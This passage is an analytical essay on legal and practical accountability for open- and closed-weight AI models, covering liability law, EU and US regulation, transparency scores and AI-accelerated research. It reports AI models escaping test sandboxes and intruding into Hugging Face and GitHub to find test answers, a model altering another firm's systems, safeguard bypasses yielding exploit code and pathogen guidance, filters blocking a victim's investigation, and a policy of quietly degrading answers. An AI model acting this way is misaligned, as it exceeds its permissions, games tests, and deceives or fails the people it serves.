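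The most effective precaution may be to keep the weights private, but the public would then lose benefits such as independent safety research. Ramakrishnan therefore prefers negligence to strict liability. Under strict liability, a developer would be liable for all the harm from a release, however careful it had been, but would receive only part of the benefit. It might therefore hold back models that do more good than harm.

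Releasing weights calls for more care beforehand, because the developer can't correct the copies later. Developers also know that people remove safeguards. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. Whether or not the answer was useful, a developer could hardly claim that such tampering was unforeseeable.

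Causation may be harder to prove. In the cleaning app example, where a stranger's fine-tuning removed a model's safety warnings, the injured customer would have to show that better testing by the original developer would have prevented the poisoning. Courts sometimes make this easier. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. But a developer can argue that a criminal would have used another model, and that argument becomes stronger as more good open models appear.

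Many losses also fall outside negligence law. Musser (2025) notes in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* that tort law doesn't generally make developers pay for economic injuries caused by bad code. If someone used an open model to attack a hospital's computers, a patient who was physically injured might have a claim, but a supplier that lost only sales probably wouldn't.

Ramakrishnan also warns that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from looking for dangers or disclosing them, because a developer that investigates a danger and then publishes anyway creates evidence against itself.

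### Donated food and donated blood

Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that a developer that gives its model away should not get more leniency than one that sells it. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) compares open-source software with donated food and blood, and extends the argument to open-weight models. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) makes the same case about AI directly, and calls the idea that openness brings immunity a relic of a discredited theory about charities.

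American charities once had legal immunity. Massachusetts adopted it in 1876, and about forty states had it by 1938. Most states abandoned it from the 1940s, partly because liability insurance had become easier to get. Legislators then worried that businesses would stop donating food, and within about a decade of California's 1977 law every state gave donors some protection, though none gave them complete immunity. A 1996 federal law protects people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith, but not if they are grossly negligent, meaning especially careless.

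Blood is the closer comparison, because even a careful blood bank could not detect every infection, just as a careful developer can't find every dangerous behaviour in a model. Almost every state rejects strict liability for infected blood but lets patients sue for negligence. Some courts have held that a blood bank can be negligent even when it follows its profession's normal practice. Courts could take the same view of AI developers if the whole industry neglected an obvious test.

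Choi shows convincingly that generosity doesn't excuse carelessness, but his comparisons fit some harms better than others. Contaminated food is already dangerous when the donor hands it over, whereas the model in the cleaning app became dangerous only after a stranger altered it. A legal duty also doesn't always lead to lawsuits. Research Choi cites had found no documented case against a food donor by 2006.

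### Criminals, licences and free speech

Developers have several other possible defences, one of which is that a criminal caused the harm. That defence fails if the risk of crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's Supreme Court held that an organisation that keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill.

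Most models have far more innocent uses than anthrax does. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. He finds it implausible that the developer should be liable merely for releasing the model. A court would probably be more willing to hold a developer liable if its model gave unusual help with something very dangerous and the developer had good reason to expect this.

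Open licences usually disclaim liability, and American courts have mostly upheld such terms since the mid-1990s, particularly when the loss is only financial. But a licence is an agreement between the developer and the people who accept it. The cleaning app's customer never accepted the model's licence, and the victim of a cyberattack wouldn't have either. The disclaimer might stop the app firm from recovering its losses from the developer, but it wouldn't stop the customer from suing the developer.

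Developers could also argue that publishing weights is free speech. American courts have treated the publication of source code as speech, but Choi finds that most courts give software little constitutional protection, because people value it mainly for what it does. He thinks a free speech defense is unlikely to defeat a claim for harm caused by running a program, though he would protect code that researchers share for academic purposes. Weights may get less protection than source code, since nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument or an explanation.

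Being poor or based abroad may protect a developer better than any of these defences. Choi acknowledges that many open-source contributors lack the money or insurance to pay damages. Meta could pay, and has offices and property within reach of American courts. Moonshot may have the money too, but an American who won a case against it might have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment.

### Product builders, modifiers and hosts

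The cleaning app's maker is much easier to sue for negligence, and it might also face strict liability for selling a defective product. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida held that Character.AI's chatbots did. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case in January 2026.

Product liability covers only commercial sale or distribution. Ramakrishnan thinks it might apply to a company that publishes weights in order to sell something else, but almost certainly not to a developer without a commercial motive. The lawsuits he lists against Character.AI, OpenAI and xAI all concern chatbots that the companies ran themselves, so they won't establish who is liable for published weights.

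Public authorities can also act against product builders. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that make fake nude images of real people. Such services often rely on altered open image models. One of the companies, Briver, agreed in 2025 to pay $100,000 and stop offering the service. The city didn't need to establish who had trained or altered the underlying models.

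Anyone who modifies a model also owes reasonable care. In Ramakrishnan's example, a university carelessly fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis as a result. The university may be liable, but he doubts that any court would blame the original developer unless the developer had reason to expect such carelessness. Under a 2025 California law, people who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that it acted autonomously.

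None of this helps if nobody knows who the modifier is. Choi recounts how someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years winning the trust of the volunteer who ran XZ Utils, a compression tool installed on hundreds of millions of computers. Jia Tan gained the power to change the code directly and, in February 2024, added a hidden way for attackers to get in. Another volunteer noticed it before it spread widely. The project's records showed exactly which changes Jia Tan had made, but security researchers suspect a group of hackers invented the name.

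GitHub doesn't require users to register under a traceable identity. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also gives American hosts a strong defence, since it generally prevents courts from holding websites liable for what their users post. That defence has begun to weaken. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving, because their claim concerned the app's design, not anyone's posts.

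Someone injured by a model from Hugging Face might similarly argue that the site was badly designed because it didn't scan files or verify uploaders. Choi compares hosts to blood banks and favours giving them duties of this kind, but says courts have decided too few cases to show where the limits are. In the European Union, a host generally isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, provided it acts promptly once it finds out. Cheng (2025), in *Code as Content*, criticises lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic for writing platform rules without enough thought for how sites like GitHub work.

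A company that runs an open model for paying customers probably has a weaker defence than a site that only stores files, because the company's own computers produce any harmful answer.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

A High Court judgment in London shows that legal responsibility can depend on who released a particular version of a model. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models that sometimes produced pictures with imitations of Getty's watermarks. Several organisations had released the early versions, including a research group at a Munich university and the company Runway.

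In November 2025 the judge found a small number of trade mark infringements. For the first generation of models, she held Stability liable only where people used them through the company's own online services, not for downloads that other organisations had made available. But she rejected Stability's argument that users alone were responsible for the pictures they generated.

The judge also dismissed a copyright claim because the models did not store copies of Getty's photographs. Getty later received permission to appeal on that point. The trade mark ruling is narrow and doesn't decide who would pay for a physical injury, but it suggests that a claimant has to show both which model did the harm and which organisation supplied that version.

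### Europe's product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still govern older ones. The new directive expressly treats software as a product. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but companies can't claim.

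The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to its preamble, which Choi quotes, the aim is to avoid hampering innovation and research. A student who uploads a model as a hobby is therefore exempt. A developer that charges for its software, or takes personal data in exchange for it, usually isn't. It is less clear how courts would treat Alibaba, which gives away weights partly to sell cloud computing.

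The exclusion doesn't protect a business that builds free software into a product. If the cleaning app were sold in Europe, its maker would have to compensate the customer for a defect in the free model inside it. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it to others also counts as a manufacturer, though the stranger who altered the model as a hobby would probably be exempt.

When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the customer can usually sue the importer or the manufacturer's European representative. If someone downloads a model directly from a foreign developer, there may be no importer or representative to sue.

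### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act works through regulators instead of compensation. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had four main duties:

- to keep technical documentation,
- to give information to companies that build on the model,
- to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and
- to publish a summary of the training data.

Developers that release models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, this exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. The Commission presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold it is reviewing. Developers of these models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

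A rough calculation suggests that Kimi K3 is above the threshold:

training calculations ≈ 6 × weights in use × training tokens

K3 uses 104 billion weights at a time, so it would pass 10²⁵ floating-point operations after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported training its earlier Qwen3 models on 36 trillion. K3 might not qualify for the exemption in any case, because guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025 rule out licences that restrict commercial use, and Moonshot requires some large hosts to sign a separate agreement.

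Under the same guidelines, a modifier usually becomes a provider with duties of its own if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The stranger's light fine-tuning would be far below this threshold. Cursor's Composer 2 would be well above it, because Cursor used about three times as much computing power in its own training as had gone into the underlying Kimi model. The modifier's duties cover only what it changed.

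The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. ComplexDiscovery reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

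The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, which would stop it from supplying the model in Europe but leave downloaded copies in use.

### American rules for powerful models

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also cover open models. SB 53 applies when a developer makes a model available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing its weights. Both laws require developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety precautions and report serious incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, and New York gives them 72 hours. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

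The laws are narrow. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold, and its fullest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. By the same rough calculation, K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to be covered. Meta exceeds the revenue threshold, but its open models are covered only if their training exceeded the computing threshold. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Only the state can enforce either law, so an injured person can't sue for compensation under them, although a developer's broken safety promise might help to prove negligence.

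The federal government has only the voluntary framework it adopted in August. ComplexDiscovery explains that the June 2026 executive order behind it lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before release, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. MacCarthy says that little is known about the framework, but that it apparently excludes all open-weight models, Chinese and American. He considers it voluntary in name only for closed developers, because the government could threaten to impose export controls on those that refuse. If he is right, a developer can avoid federal review by publishing a model's weights.

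In August Meta disclosed that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had altered another company's systems during a test, and MacCarthy thinks it would be senseless to exempt a later version from testing just because Meta plans to release it openly. He also thinks the United States could at least partly enforce a ban on a dangerous open model, because it has power over Hugging Face and the big cloud companies. Such a ban would still do little to stop users and hosts abroad.

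People who use an open model to commit a crime face the same criminal law as anyone else. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting computer crimes that involve AI. Prosecutors in such a case must find the person and prove what they did, whether or not the weights were public.

The third premise is therefore wrong as a general claim. It is closest to true when an anonymous person alters a model, someone else runs it privately, and the developer is abroad or took reasonable care. But when an established business puts the model in a product, an injured customer usually has someone to sue.

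| Actor | Main legal duty | Practical obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Reasonable care before release, and duties under the AI Act and state laws for some models | Proof that carelessness caused the harm, and developers that are abroad or can't pay |
| Modifier | Reasonable care, and duties under the AI Act after very extensive changes | False names |
| Host | In Europe, prompt action once it knows of illegal material; in the United States, mostly unsettled | Section 230 |
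| Product builder | Reasonable care, and in Europe compensation for defects even without carelessness | Small firms that can't pay, and foreign ones that are hard to reach |
| User | Reasonable care, and obedience to criminal law | Identifying the person and recovering evidence from a private machine |

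## Whether closed developers are more accountable

The accountability argument's fourth premise is that closed release does better than open release on control, tracing and penalties. A closed developer runs its model on computers it controls, so it can do several things that the publisher of a model can't do for copies other people run:

- keep a record of requests and replies,
- suspend a user,
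- correct the model for everyone at once, and
- withdraw it.

A government can order a developer under its jurisdiction to do any of these. Hosts of open models can take similar steps, but only with their own customers.

In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian (2026), argues that a developer's power to cut people off matters less than it seems, because it comes from a contract with customers, and the people Dario Amodei worries about were never customers. That last claim is too strong, since the four hacking groups that CrowdStrike studied used Anthropic's closed models as well as DeepSeek's open ones. But an attacker who loses access to Claude can switch to an open model, so a suspension mainly denies attackers the capabilities that open models don't yet have.

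### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

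When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, the company suspended both models for everyone.

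Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day.

Officials stopped all use of Fable three days after its release, and when Fable returned, every user got the corrected version. Neither would have been possible if its weights had been published.

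It is less clear that Anthropic deserved the penalty. Anthropic found in its own tests that every other model it tried could write the same demonstration, including several weaker Claude models and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, none of which the order covered. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but if it is right, the government punished one company for something that many models could do.

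The government didn't explain itself well either. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, in Fortune). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful models, quick notice of serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for government research. These promises made the company accountable to the government, but the public couldn't judge either of them very well. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly rely on this kind of private disclosure, which can't create public accountability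 by itself.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't examine a closed model's weights, so they depend heavily on what its developer tells them. If developers that publish weights also disclosed more about their data, testing and users, open release would have a clear advantage.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main model, using 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources behind the model, 30 cover the model, its testing and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreeing 89% of the time, and the companies could then contest the results.

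The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the fall may be because the researchers made several indicators stricter.

The five developers whose main model was open scored about 50 on average, and the eight closed developers about 35. The difference comes from two of the open developers, IBM with 95 and the Israeli company AI21 Labs with 66. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30. Among the closed developers, Writer scored 72. Without IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, both groups average about 30. These three companies all sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do because they take on a model's risks when they build on it. The pattern is tentative because it covers only 13 companies, but who a developer sells to seems to affect how open it is about its work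 at least as much as whether it publishes its weights.

The table gives the share of indicators that some of the companies met in five areas.

| Developer | Main model | The model itself | Training data | Risks | Use | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Open | 75% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | Open | 75% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | Open | 75% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 29% |
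| IBM | Open | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Anthropic | Closed | 25% | 0% | 60% | 60% | 57% |
| Google | Closed | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 43% |
| OpenAI | Closed | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% | 71% |

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed much more than the closed developers about how their models are built, which is hard to hide once the weights are public. They disclosed little about their training data beyond its size. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed more about risks, use and monitoring.

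An open developer can't see what people do with downloaded copies, which partly explains the zeros for use. But DeepSeek and Alibaba also run their own services and could report on those. IBM's scores show that an open developer can disclose nearly everything the researchers asked about. A high score doesn't mean a model is safe. The Index covers models from 2025, when Meta's best model was still open, and doesn't score Moonshot.

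Outsiders can make up for some of this silence by testing an open model themselves. According to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet. Such tests can't show whether anyone intended the pattern.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

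In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered and stopped an AI agent that had broken into part of its systems. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July. At that point it didn't know which model had powered the agent (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards turned off. The models got out of the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to find the test answers. OpenAI's security team had also noticed the unusual activity.

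Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with closed models from commercial providers. The providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. With it they worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending stolen credentials to another company. The filters, meant to prevent misuse, had hindered a victim's investigation, though Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

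The open model helped Hugging Face reconstruct what the agent had done, but the public learned from OpenAI whose agent it was. This supports the claim that closed developers make tracing easier, because OpenAI could investigate its own models' activity. It also shows that tracing depends heavily on the developer's willingness to come forward.

OpenAI's description of the incident changed during its review. Its first post mentioned GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model". A week later, it said the second model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that the models had got into four accounts on other companies' services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. Fortune (2026) noted that Hugging Face's post hadn't named the outside software whose flaw the models exploited, and argued that fully understanding the incident required more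 detail from OpenAI and anyone else involved.

CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check the findings of its investigation. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed to assess the models' behaviour and planned to publish their findings and the terms of their engagement. But OpenAI brought in these reviewers itself, and its own Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. OpenAI also chose its own remedies, which included deactivating and encrypting the prototype and tightening controls on its research systems. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) pointed out that the government's voluntary reviews would not have caught the problem, because it arose before the stage at which those reviews apply.

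Other closed developers had similar discretion. According to MacCarthy, Meta had been selling Muse Spark 1.1 for almost four weeks when it disclosed that the model had intruded into another company's systems.

### Kimi K3 leaves its test environment

The American security startup Frontier Security reported in August that Kimi K3 had also got out of a test environment. Frontier had built the environment with Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute. K3 discovered that it could reach the code-sharing site GitHub, downloaded the test's public files and searched them for solutions, according to *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026). K3 did not break into anyone's systems.

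Frontier and the institute disagreed about who was at fault. The environment's settings allowed some connections to GitHub, though Frontier said it hadn't meant to permit internet access. The institute replied that users are responsible for configuring Inspect and that Frontier had offered no evidence for its claims (Insurance Journal, 2026). Moonshot didn't immediately respond to questions from Bloomberg or Reuters. It had less to answer for than OpenAI did, because nobody had been harmed, but the public explanation came from Frontier and the institute, neither of which had made the model.

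Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, concluded that K3 lacks internal guardrails. UK AISI and CAISI had similarly found in their tests that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. But the incident is weak evidence that open models behave worse than closed ones, because OpenAI's models, with some safeguards off, had also gone looking for test answers and broken into another company to get them.

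Because K3's weights are public, another laboratory could repeat Frontier's test and help settle the dispute. Outsiders need OpenAI's cooperation to examine its prototype. But OpenAI could shut its prototype down, which Moonshot can't do with K3.

### Concentrated control as an accountability problem

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that closed developers' power is itself unaccountable. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but he objects to letting a handful of companies decide who may work with the best models and what research they may do.

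Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy that could quietly make Claude's answers worse for users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed it in June 2026 after researchers complained. Konwinski objects mainly to Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to decide, more than to the policy itself. The reversal shows that criticism can influence a closed developer. But critics first have to know about a policy, and a user who got a slightly worse answer might never have suspected one.

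Krikorian worries less about the model than about the harness, the software around it that determines what the model can access, remember and do. The same open model can run a fraudulent call centre or a medical advice line, depending on the harness. He thinks the big laboratories are making their harnesses hard to leave, and compares their customers to farmers who own their tractors but can't control the software inside. A customer who can easily leave can punish a bad supplier without going to court. Being able to leave gives less protection to people who never chose the supplier, such as those the fraudulent call centre rings.

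Supporters of closed release can reply that a few known companies are easier to regulate than thousands of unknown ones. The events of June support this argument. The government could order Anthropic to restrict two models and ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, but it couldn't send orders or requests to everyone with a copy of K3.

However, the most capable open models also come from only a few companies, even though thousands of unknown people modify and run them. A regulator could question Meta as easily before an open release as before a closed one. Moonshot is harder to question because it is in China, rather than because its models are open. Having few companies to regulate is therefore an advantage of closed models mostly after release, when the developer still controls every authorised copy.

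In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that restraining a few companies would achieve much, because he thinks many models could have done what OpenAI's did. He notes that the Czech company Aisle matched Mythos's results in finding software flaws with a smaller, cheaper model and a better harness. But finding flaws is only part of an intrusion, and K3 was well behind the best American models in simulated attacks. So regulating the leading closed developers would probably still delay the spread of the most dangerous abilities, at least until open models caught up.

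Konwinski's objection still holds despite this reply, because companies that are easy to regulate may still go largely unregulated. A government has fewer companies to question when development is concentrated, but it must also have the authority to question them and be willing to use it.

### What each form of release does better

The fourth premise is right about control and mostly right about tracing and penalties, but open release makes it easier for outsiders to judge the model.

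Neither open nor closed release makes developers explain their decisions. DeepSeek can disclose almost nothing about how people use its services even if it publishes its weights, and OpenAI can publish its own account of an intrusion while keeping its weights private. Useful records are more likely to exist when the model that injures someone is closed, but the injured person may need a court or regulator to get them.

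## Whether accountability keeps pace when capability compounds

Courts and regulators work slowly, and AI models can change a great deal in the meantime. The changes may also speed up, because capability can compound, meaning that each gain helps to produce the next. This compounding can happen in three places.

| Where capability compounds | What accumulates | Who holds the records | Who could stop it |
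|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a laboratory that uses AI for AI research | Better models, research methods and tools | The laboratory | Its managers, or a government with authority over it |
| Across an open ecosystem, where developers build on one another's releases | Published weights, code and methods | Repositories and modifiers, each with a part | Nobody, though any developer can stop publishing |
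| Inside an organisation that improves its own copy of a model | Fine-tuned versions and the organisation's own data | The organisation | The organisation, or a court or regulator that knows about the system |

The industry letter that Microsoft published treats improvement by users as a benefit, because open weights let organisations own "self-improving models" and the knowledge they build up. Suppose an insurer runs an open model on its claims and retrains it each month on its latest decisions. Staff correct the mistakes they notice, but the ones they miss go into the next round of training as correct answers, so the model may learn to repeat them. The model's developer sees none of this, but the insurer can see it and return to an earlier version if it has kept each version and its training examples. A court could also demand those files. Nobody knows how many organisations retrain models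 this way.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed outside evidence about compounding in a laboratory concerns Anthropic, where four METR researchers spent 11 weeks, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The blogger Zvi quotes their main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly helps to build better AI.) Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

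METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

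If AI doubles the speed of progress, it must speed up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the progress and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

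0.5 from compute + 3 × 0.5 from algorithms = 2

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms follows a square root:

progress in algorithms = √(labour × computing for experiments)

Tripling that progress without more computing for experiments takes nine times the labour. Cotra puts the range at four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because researchers find the easiest improvements first. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally, but the match is only weak support for the estimate. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing. The calculation also depends heavily on its assumptions. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, about five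 times the labour would be enough.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* describes slower and less even change. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks AI agents could complete alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. Researchers clearly valued the help, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day. Yet Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's main one, found only a small increase in its rate of progress.

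The two companies may really differ, or benchmarks may exaggerate what AI adds to everyday research. Naam takes the second view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and points out that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predicted. METR also found a weakness in models' judgement in its own tests. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

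AI is probably making research at Anthropic considerably faster, at least on work that a program can grade, but this does not yet prove runaway growth. A laboratory could get one large boost from AI and then continue at a steady, faster pace. Cotra notes that even holding the new pace requires AI's contribution to keep growing, because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

### Building on other people's releases

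Progress in an open ecosystem can compound without AI doing any of the research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, 82 documented steps cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Each step made training about 4% faster on average, and together the steps made it 33 times as fast.

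METR had six AI models try to improve on one of the later records, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no improvement. Human contributors spent roughly $2,500 worth of time on each 1% gain. Newer models may do better, but people had produced nearly all the gains in this project.

Speedrun contributors share methods and code, which they can combine. Altered weights are much harder to merge, so capability may not compound in the same way within a family of models. The lineage audits described earlier found one family five generations deep, but they traced descent and did not measure whether each generation was more capable than the one before. A fifth-generation model may be smaller, more specialised or worse than its ancestor.

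The speedrun also documents each improvement, so anyone can find the step that introduced a fault. By contrast, if descriptions on Hugging Face kept halving in length at each step, a fifth-generation model would have a sixteenth of the original documentation. Open improvements that build on one another can therefore be traced, but someone has to require records before accepting each contribution.

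### The accountability lag

More capable AI also lets institutions do more, and their oversight may not keep up. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* calls this widening gap an accountability lag. Making one more decision with AI takes almost no additional resources, but examining a disputed decision still takes attention, evidence and someone with the authority to change it.

The essay's clearest example is PXDX, a system that reportedly let doctors at the American health insurer Cigna reject claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor was formally responsible for every decision but could hardly have considered any of them. Patients received a vaguely worded letter and had to go through an additional review before they could dispute the decision. With AI agents, the chance to intervene may also pass before a person sees the result, because agents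 can make several decisions in one continuous run.

The essay borrows a term from economics to describe how well an institution keeps up. Accountability elasticity is the degree to which its capacity to explain, intervene, hear challenges and correct mistakes grows as its activity grows. The essay maintains that measuring this needs no formula. The following one is therefore not from the essay, but it makes the idea easier to work with:

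elasticity = log(capacity after ÷ capacity before) ÷ log(activity after ÷ activity before)

Suppose an insurer's decisions increase tenfold in a year while its staff of reviewers grows by 20%. The elasticity is log 1.2 ÷ log 10, or about 0.08. Each reviewer now has about 8.3 times as many decisions to check (10 ÷ 1.2). A reviewer who used to spend ten minutes on a decision now has 72 seconds, and after another year like this would have less than nine seconds. With an elasticity of 1, the time per decision would stay the same.

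### Whether review has to grow with activity

The formula treats every decision as equally in need of review, which is too pessimistic if AI becomes more reliable. An insurer that makes 10,000 decisions with an error rate of 2% makes 200 mistakes. If it makes 100,000 decisions with an error rate of 0.2%, it still makes 200. Reviewers would have the same number of mistakes to correct, but they would have to find them among ten times as many decisions.

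Software could help find the decisions that need review. If a second model screened all 100,000 decisions and passed one in fifty to a person, people would review only 2,000. This works if the second model picks the right decisions, but it may share the first model's blind spots. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes. Even with automated screening, patients would still need someone with the authority to reverse a decision.

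Liability can grow with a company's activity even if the courts don't expand. Suppose one decision in 10,000 causes an injury that costs $50,000. A company that makes a million decisions a year faces claims of $5 million, and one that makes ten million faces $50 million. The larger company has ten times as much reason to prevent mistakes, even though no court has examined any of its harmless decisions. American law does not need new principles for this. California has barred defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy since January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford paper that argues that a system's autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility.

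But people sue only if they know someone has wronged them and the loss is large enough to justify a lawsuit. A patient with a vague rejection letter may not know that a doctor spent 1.2 seconds on the claim. Liability therefore works better for a few serious, visible injuries than for many small or hidden ones.

The Stanford essay is about institutions that use AI, so its argument doesn't automatically apply to open models. An insurer chooses how many claims to give its AI and could hire reviewers or slow down, but nobody chooses how many people will alter or run Kimi K3. New users can bring their own reviewers, though. If 1,000 clinics download a model and each has a doctor check its advice, review grows in step with use.

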